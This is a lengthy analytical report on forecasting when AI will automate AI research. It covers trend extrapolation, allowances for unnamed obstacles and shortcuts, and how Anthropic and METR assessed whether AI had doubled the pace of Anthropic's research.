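Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for the AC from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because he chose the uncertain numbers for all three. The forecasters tried to choose values before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked ones that confirmed their existing views.

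### Can a trend hide a missing capability?

The most serious objection to extrapolation is that a smooth trend in one measure is no evidence about an ability the measure leaves out. For example, a child's steady growth in height doesn't show whether the child can read.

This objection applies especially to time horizons, because METR's tasks are mostly well-specified. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of METR's newer tasks that need judgement. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the same might not be true of tasks whose answers are hard to check.

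Task length doesn't fully explain success even on METR's own tasks. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often an AI system always succeeded or always failed when it repeated a task. This happened 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on length and chance, so something else about the tasks makes a large difference.

An ability that the measure leaves out may be improving on a similar trend but lagging behind. METR (2026) reported that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. That gap is about five to seven doublings, or 19 to 24 months at the current rate. METR has found exponential growth in other kinds of work too. If research judgement lags by as much and grows as fast, a forecast from software tasks would be about two years too early. If it grows more slowly, the error would be larger, and nobody has enough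 data to say which is true.

Uplift is a better answer to the objection, because it is measured on real work. If AI systems can't interpret experiments, their users have to, which lowers the measured uplift. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project applied this argument to AI systems' poor judgement and dishonesty, which have presumably already reduced uplift. The uplift trend also reflects how quickly developers have removed such obstacles in the past. Kokotajlo describes the last ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome", and a forecaster who had stopped extrapolating at each of them would have done badly.

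However, an obstacle can have little effect on uplift now and a very large one later. Suppose AI doubles the speed of 95% of the work today, and this speed-up doubles every 5 months, but AI can't help at all with the other 5%. The bottleneck formula gives the following results.

| Months from now | Uplift if AI helps with everything | Uplift if 5% stays human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
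| 10 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 17.0 | 9.4 |
| 25 | 33.0 | 12.7 |

For the first five months, the difference between the two cases is too small for any survey to detect. After two years, one company has passed Kokotajlo's threshold of 20 and the other can never reach it. Halstead raised the same possibility, that uplift will slow down if judgement and honesty improve more slowly than technical skill and more technical skill can't replace them. Davidson makes a similar point about computing power. He thinks the doubling of progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would prevent a speed-up, but that the shortage could still take effect later.

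The outcomes so far therefore show that no missing capability has stopped progress. They are weaker evidence about whether AI can do the last few per cent of the work, which is the difference between a very productive human team and autonomous AI research.

OpenAI's records of its own research tasks are a useful check on the benchmarks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. By the rough rule from the email example, both sets of figures imply a 50% time horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and about 3 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every four months, which is close to METR's rate, but it was still less than a tenth of METR's 40 hours.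 The comparison between March and October is rough because staff may have given the agents different kinds of work in October.

By the same rule, a 50% time horizon of 3 hours implies an 80% time horizon of about 45 minutes. Naam estimates that OpenAI's 80% time horizon was only about 12 minutes in September, when an extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours, and that it had grown much more slowly than the extrapolations since June. Agents seem to fail at many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. Some of those tasks may have been impossible, or the agents may have lacked access to something they needed. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for customers. If the success rate for writing that code stayed at 25% while the others rose, the average would keep improving, but the company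 would still need engineers.

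## How much should a forecast allow for obstacles nobody has named?

A list of gaps can leave out an obstacle, and a trend may show no sign of one until AI has taken over nearly all the work. Forecasters therefore need to allow for obstacles nobody has named, which means estimating how likely such an obstacle is and how long researchers would take to overcome it.

### Something is missing, or nothing is

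AI 2027's list of gaps includes a row for everything else, which added some delay to every simulation. But if the named gaps are the only ones, there will be no extra delay. A mixture model treats the case with unnamed gaps separately from the case without them.

Suppose the named gaps will close in two years. There is a 50% chance that nothing else is missing, in which case AI crosses the threshold at that point. Otherwise an unnamed obstacle causes a further delay, which averages five years. If the delay follows an exponential distribution, researchers who are still stuck always have the same chance of overcoming the obstacle in the next month, however long they have already tried. The chance of a delay under two years is then 1 − *e*<sup>−2/5</sup>, or about 33%, and the chance of crossing the threshold within four years is:

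0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *e*<sup>−2/5</sup>) ≈ 66%.

In the mixture model, a crossing within four years is more likely than not, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than ten. The extra delay averages two and a half years across both cases, so a forecaster who added that average to the first two years would predict a crossing in four and a half years, and might conclude that four years was too soon. The table shows how the chance of crossing within four years depends on the two estimates.

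| Chance that an obstacle exists | Average delay of 1 year | Average delay of 5 years | Average delay of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 87% | 82% |
| 50% | 93% | 66% | 56% |
| 80% | 89% | 46% | 30% |

Some unforeseen obstacles will almost certainly appear, but one that takes only about a year to overcome hardly matters. It is more useful to ask whether any of them could take many years.

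The example also assumes that researchers make no progress on the obstacle until the named gaps close. If ordinary research is already reducing the obstacle, the chance of crossing within four years rises to 78%. Doubling the pace of research would have the same effect if it halved the average delay.

The exponential distribution probably understates the chance of long delays. An obstacle that remains unsolved after five years of work is likely to be one of the harder ones, so the expected remaining wait should grow the longer it goes unsolved.

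### Counting incomplete lists

One way to estimate the chance that something is missing is to check how often earlier lists were incomplete. In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a few observations. If something happened on *s* of *n* occasions, his rule of succession gives the chance that it will happen next time:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The rule assumes that every frequency from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the first observation. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

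Suppose people made four lists of what AI lacked, and a new gap appeared after each one. The rule gives an 83% chance (5/6) that a fifth list is also incomplete. If the new gap caused an average delay of five years, this would reduce the chance of crossing within four years from 66% to 44%. With an average delay of one year, the chance would still be 89%, so the count is of little use without an estimate of how much delay a new gap would cause.

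The four lists must also be comparable with the fifth. Frey and Osborne's 2013 account of what computers could do, for instance, doesn't belong in the count, because it failed when AI overcame a supposed limit, not when a new gap appeared.

Any record compiled today would also be biased, because a list can prove incomplete at any time but can't be confirmed complete until AI crosses the threshold. Suppose that four of six careful lists have proved incomplete and two are still open. A critic who counted only the settled lists would find four failures out of four, and Laplace's rule of succession would then give a 5/6, or 83%, chance that the next list is incomplete. If the two open lists later turned out to be complete, the rule would give 5/8, or 63%.

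Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, examined what Laplace's rule implies about AGI. AI research began in 1956 and had not produced AGI after 64 years, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as an attempt, instead of each year, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

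Davidson's solution was to replace complete ignorance with a rough estimate of how hard such projects usually are. Suppose the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*. In the simplest version of the method, the chance for the next year after *n* years of failure is:

1 / (*N* + *n*).

Davidson's central value for *N* was 300, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies. With a starting chance that low, early success was already unlikely, so the 64 years without it lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. This version gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Allowing for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power raised Davidson's estimate to about 8%, and he found values from 1% to 18% plausible.

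These figures deliberately ignore how capable AI systems have become, which is now by far the most important evidence, so they are no longer useful as forecasts. But the correction also works for lists of gaps. If a forecaster believes that a careful list has a 20% chance of being incomplete, they might give that belief the same weight as having seen five lists, one of them incomplete. After four more lists, all incomplete, the estimate rises to (1 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 56%, well below 83%.

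### Comparison with other projects

The record of similar projects could also show how long a delay to expect. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer than planned. In a 1994 experiment by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They took 56 days on average, so even their worst-case estimates left out some of what would go wrong.

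The usual way to allow for unnamed obstacles is reference class forecasting, which bases the estimate on how similar projects turned out rather than on the details of the plan. The students took about 1.6 times as long to finish their theses as they expected. If AI research overran by the same factor, closing the named gaps would take a little over three years instead of a forecast two. But there is no particular reason to think AI research will overrun by as much as a student's thesis, and it is hard to say which projects would be a better guide.

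Davidson listed 11 major scientific and technological achievements that took a median of 75 years. A project that began in 1956 and took that long would finish in 2031. That date is probably too early, because the list contains only successes, and a project still unfinished after 70 years is likely to take longer than the median.

Computer chess suggests, by contrast, that a forecaster can allow too much for unnamed obstacles. Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that people had once expected a computer to become world champion within ten years, and that ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. He joked that everything takes longer than expected, even for people who allow for this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. A forecaster who always added ten years would have been right for decades but badly wrong in 1996.

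The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, applies only to people's own tasks. They tend to overestimate how long other people will take. The leaders of AI companies are predicting their own work, but most other forecasters are outside observers, so the two groups may need to correct their forecasts in opposite directions.

### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

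Recent forecasts fit this pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders expected it to be slightly faster than it was, and what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. The planning fallacy may not be the only reason for their error, because company leaders also benefit from optimistic predictions.

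The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. But an AI solution to one of those prize problems appeared in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In effect, he had allowed for an obstacle that turned out to be much smaller in mathematics than he feared.

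An analysis that Kelsey Piper helped write found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters. Another, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that participants in a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

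Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, who also made errors in both directions. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of that year with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
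| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasts that allowed for rapid progress overestimated its pace. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding reasonably strong arguments that AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of progress, but only to about 75% of the pace in AI 2027. However, AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

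Forecasters have underestimated technical progress more often than they have overestimated it. Forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise a forecast should revise it now, so this record is a reason to expect benchmark results sooner. It is a weaker reason to expect autonomous AI research sooner, because AI could pass benchmarks faster than expected and still lack something that none of them test.

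No comparable record exists for the threshold itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that no forecasts of AGI have resolved, so nobody's accuracy can be checked. It also reports that, in surveys of AI experts, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year. When opinions change that quickly, an error of several years in either direction would not be surprising.

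Obstacles outside research may be even harder to foresee. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters have done much better on technical progress than on politics, geopolitics and culture. Their success with capabilities came largely from extending steady trends, which rarely works for political change. A war or political crisis that cut off the chip supply could delay AI research even if no capability was missing, and many published forecasts assume no such disruptions.

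### Adjusting a model by judgement

When forecasters have no good record to rely on, they often run a model and then adjust its answer by judgement. In April 2025, Lifland moved his median date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown flaws, a decision that looked wise by the end of 2025.

The adjustment looks less wise now. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, a similar but somewhat easier milestone, had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, after signs of a sharp acceleration, Lifland and colleagues expected even the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. If they are right, the original forecast of December 2028 was already too late, and the adjustment made it later still. Lifland had good reason to distrust his model, but an unknown flaw can make a model's forecast too late as well as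 too early.

In August 2026 Lifland again set his forecast later than the model's, but by a smaller margin than before because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns, so he adjusted the whole range of dates, lowering these figures to 60% and 80%.

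A reduction of 10 percentage points roughly doubles the chance that the Automated Coder will still not exist in 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. This is close to assuming a chance of about 1 in 8 that the model leaves out an obstacle that lasts beyond 2035. Halstead's kind of adjustment is more informative than adding a year to the median, which doesn't specify how likely such long delays are.

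Halstead also adjusted the time between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead set a minimum of six months for this stage to allow for slow research steps the model might have left out, which made the forecast later. Until recently, the model had left out one such step, the time a company needs to retrain its AI systems with better algorithms. In other simulations, Halstead set a maximum of two, five or ten years, which made the forecast earlier, because the model also left out AI's ability to speed up the design and production of chips.

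Forecasters should also avoid counting the same delay twice. A forecast based on uplift already includes some of the delay from AI's weaknesses, named or not. A forecast that adds up the delays from named gaps includes none from unnamed ones, so it needs a larger allowance for them.

### Multiplying too many obstacles

A forecaster who tries to be thorough can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing more obstacles to it. Suppose someone lists ten obstacles to autonomous AI research and gives AI an 80% chance of overcoming each one by 2030. If the obstacles are independent, the chance of overcoming all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. With twenty such obstacles it would be about 1%, although thinking of ten more does not make research any harder.

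Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, calls this mistake the multiple stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so no more than a 2% chance of passing all six. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. On Silver's figures, he had only a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

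Silver's arithmetic would have been correct if every stage had been necessary and each 50% had taken account of success at the earlier ones. Estimating such probabilities in advance is hard, because a candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably much stronger than he first appeared, and people who only imagine him surviving them tend not to raise their estimates enough. The sixth stage, a contested convention, also turned out to be unnecessary, because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth.

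The same reasoning applies to the ten obstacles. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current training methods are very general, so that AI has a 98% chance of overcoming each obstacle. Otherwise the methods are narrow, and the chance is 62%. The average is still 80%, but the chance of overcoming all ten is now:

(0.98<sup>10</sup> + 0.62<sup>10</sup>) / 2 ≈ 41%.

This is almost four times the figure for independent obstacles. After AI has overcome five obstacles, the methods are probably general, and the chance of overcoming the sixth is 95%.

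Reasoning by stages can reveal a requirement that a forecaster had forgotten, and multiplying the probabilities is valid if they are conditional. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he calls it a "doomed methodology" and advises against using it at all. But forecasters should check the result against a direct estimate of the whole. If a forecaster would have said 50% before listing the stages and gets 11% afterwards, the list should contain some new fact about AI that explains the change. If it contains only ten things that might go wrong, most of the change probably comes from the method.

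### Allowing for shortcuts

There may also be shortcuts nobody has named. AI might do autonomous research without a capability that everyone considered necessary, just as Deep Blue won at chess without human judgement. Or one advance might supply several missing capabilities at once.

For example, the time horizons that Redwood Research reported on easily checked programming tasks were about 20 times as long as those on METR's standard tasks. The author had expected a factor of only about four, and now expected AI to be useful at a lower level of general ability and progress to be faster that year.

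Suppose the mixture model also includes a 20% chance that a shortcut closes the named gaps in one year instead of two. The chance of crossing within four years rises from 66% to 68%, but the chance of crossing within 18 months rises from zero to 11%. Because shortcuts mostly affect how soon AI might cross the threshold, while obstacles mostly affect how long the wait might be, a forecaster who allows only for obstacles will tend to be too confident that AI won't cross soon.

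The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it is plausible that progress will slow down or stop before 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. It says a shortage of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI speeding up its own research could cause an acceleration.

Forecasters can exaggerate the chance that shortcuts will work, too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen, which is the opposite of Silver's mistake. If ten possible shortcuts each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. But the ten may depend on the same assumption, such as AI systems being able to learn from their own work. If that assumption is false, all ten could fail.

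### What passing a milestone is worth

The allowance should shrink when AI passes a milestone without meeting a new obstacle. How much it should shrink depends on how likely the milestone was to reveal an obstacle if one existed. If that chance is *d*, then by Bayes' theorem:

new odds of an obstacle = old odds × (1 − *d*).

Suppose the chance of an unnamed obstacle is 50%, or odds of 1:1, and an AI system then completes several long research projects at a company, on problems it has never seen. If an obstacle existed, these projects would have had a 40% chance of revealing it. None appears, so the odds fall to 0.6:1, a 37.5% chance. If the named gaps would still take two years to close, the chance of crossing the threshold within four years rises from 66% to 75%. A second, equally informative success on a different kind of project would lower the chance of an obstacle to 26% and raise the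 chance of crossing to 82%.

Passing another benchmark of well-specified tasks is much weaker evidence. If the benchmark had only a 5% chance of revealing an existing obstacle, passing it lowers the probability that there is one from 50% to 49%. Passing twenty such benchmarks would lower it to 26% if their chances of revealing the obstacle were independent, but by much less if they all tested the same skills, because a benchmark that repeats an earlier one has almost no chance of revealing anything new.

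If a new obstacle appears, the forecaster should add it to the list with its own estimate. The discovery is also a reason to expect more unlisted obstacles. After four incomplete lists, Laplace's rule gives an 83% chance that the next is incomplete. One more incomplete list would raise this to 86%, while a complete list would lower it to 71%, a larger change because that result was less expected.

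The research tests of 2026 were more likely than most benchmarks to reveal an unnamed obstacle, because some of them required AI to carry out whole projects. The weakness they revealed most consistently was poor judgment of how much a result shows, which researchers had already named in 2025. This is mild evidence that existing lists of obstacles include many of the important ones. It can't be strong evidence, because that weakness may be hiding others.

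The strongest evidence of an unnamed obstacle would be a long wait after the named gaps had closed. Suppose that, if nothing else is missing, AI has an 80% chance of crossing the threshold within a year of the gaps closing, since companies need time to put the new abilities to use. Suppose also that the chance is only 18% if an obstacle remains, because it would take five years on average to overcome. A year without a crossing would then raise a 50% probability of an obstacle to 80%. But people would probably disagree about whether the named gaps had closed, especially one as hard to measure as poor research taste.

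## How do developers and evaluators judge whether the threshold has been crossed?

AI companies have to decide what precautions each new model needs before everyone agrees on what AI lacks. A company can argue that its model still lacks something essential for autonomous AI research, or it can measure whether AI has already sped up the research. In February 2026 Anthropic mostly argued that something was missing, and by the autumn it was mostly measuring the pace of its own research. METR reviewed both efforts.

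### Arguing that a model can't do the work

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The company focused on AI research because it understood that field best and expected automation to appear there early.

Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees rather than on failed tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven chose "unlikely", the lowest available answer, which meant a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed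 the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this evidence inadequate. Employees who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 1 in 1,000, so the survey could have hidden serious worries among all 16 participants. Anthropic had told them that the survey would help it rule a higher risk level in or out, and had labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that the employees could judge this well, since people in its own experiments had badly misjudged AI's effect on their work.

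Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. If four of the 16 had misread the question, two in each direction, checking only the worrying answers would have corrected two mistakes and left the two that made the risk look lower. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees it questioned, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, so METR wrote in its original review that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

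The argument also had a gap, because good evidence that AI can't do all of AI research would not rule out a dramatic acceleration of that research. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only set the direction. By the bottleneck formula, such systems could make research many times faster while still lacking an essential ability.

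METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research, and METR's own tests supported the same conclusion. But a company can get evidence from public use only after it releases a model, so that evidence can't help it decide whether to release the model, and it is never available for models that only the company's staff use.

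METR recommended asking more people, wording the questions neutrally, and letting respondents give any percentage or at least choose "<1%". A better survey would still depend on employees noticing what a model lacks, which is hard even for people who work with it every day.

More benchmark scores would not necessarily help evaluators judge whether the threshold has been crossed. When METR (2026) assessed the research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. In another, it had to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Two months later, Kinniment and colleagues warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting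 harder to measure.

### Measuring the pace instead

Benchmark scores also do not show whether AI development has become faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* illustrates this with CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic concludes that determining whether development has sped up requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

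The company's safety policy now includes a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026 as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects that overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

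A company could meet both conditions and still need all its researchers, so they mark a much earlier point than autonomous AI research. Their advantage is that nobody has to know what AI still lacks to apply them.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private version's figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

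METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2, but a policy with a sharp limit gives a company a reason to care which side of it an uncertain estimate falls on.

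Cotra reports that at the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Counting expectations lets a company take precautions before the acceleration is obvious, but outsiders can't verify the date of the crossing because it depends partly on the company's own forecast.

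### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By then METR had published its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens for the work. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not test them for missing abilities.

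Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. In METR's main analysis, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR made other choices in the analysis, such as a different assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean little acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't establish that the rate of progress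 has doubled.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, in which case some of the later rise isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend is presumably the better guide to its progress.

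Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump and then carried on at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who looked only at public models could have argued this, because Claude Mythos was so much better than the models before it. But METR also included unreleased models, and these kept to the steeper trend, which makes the argument hard to sustain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. This matters because forecasters should extend only the lasting part of the acceleration. Even if the lasting rate is 1.63 times the old one, that is more than two-thirds of the increase from 1 to 1.9.

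METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the cause. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI's help.

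*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most important finding for working out what AI still lacks, but it is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of the February risk report. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

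AP (2026) summarised the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at choosing research questions or judging how much a result shows.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

For overall progress to double, Cotra estimates, AI must be giving Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 10.

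The acceleration has to come from better algorithms, because the growth in training compute has not sped up. If better algorithms used to provide a share *a* of all progress, and now improve *x* times as fast, the overall pace is *ax* + (1 − *a*). For this to equal 2:

*x* = 1 + 1/*a*.

Algorithms must now improve 3 times as fast if they provided half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

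Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of each. If only labour has increased, the uplift has to be *x*², which is between 4 and 9.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift to maintain the new pace. Suppose research effort (labour and computing power combined) previously had to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If algorithms now improve twice as fast, effort has to double every six months. In that time, ordinary hiring and new chips increase it by a factor of only 1.4. AI must provide another factor of 1.4, and because effort grows with the square root of labour, the uplift must double. An uplift of 4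 at the start would have to be 8 after six months. This is why Cotra raises the estimate from 4–9 to roughly 10.

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people have to divide the work and keep each other informed, so they rarely get ten times as much done as one.

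In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from the best internal model at about 12 on average in October. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but staff have overestimated such things before. Brinsa reports that people voted with emoji and that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Other assumptions give much lower figures. Kwa thought an uplift of about 3.5 would double overall progress. Kwa used Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, but that makes only a modest difference. The formula gives an uplift of 3.5 to 7.4 when applied to Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for algorithms. Kwa's figure is lower mainly because it leaves out the fixed contribution of training compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Cotra seems right to include both, although nobody knows how much to allow for them.

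An uplift of 10 is also hard to reconcile with earlier estimates. In spring 2026 Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that AI was making Anthropic's researchers work as if they were 1.55 times as fast (Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration"). If the uplift was 10 by October, AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) grew from 0.55 to 9, doubling four times in about six months, or once every six weeks. Kokotajlo had estimated one doubling every five months. An uplift of 3.5 in October would imply a doubling every two and a half to three months, which is fast but closer to the trend in the staff surveys. So the spring guess was probably too low, the figure of 10 too high, or both.

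### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

METR's result surprised the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues interpreted it as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, since AI accounts for about 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 in METR's estimate. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, such an acceleration by November 2026 had a less than 4% chance. METR's result put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

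They responded with several new forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), their milestone for AI that could replace the best human researchers.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
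| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI speeding up its own development | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The straight-line method, which assumes no further acceleration, gives July 2027 with fixed estimates and September 2027 when the forecasters allow for uncertainty in those estimates. The figure from Davidson's model holds only if AI research can keep accelerating without more chips. Taking everything into account, all the forecasters expected SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks would follow before 2028. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had previously given even odds of SAR before 2029.

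The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Two rely on the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, and others use METR's estimate of acceleration. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

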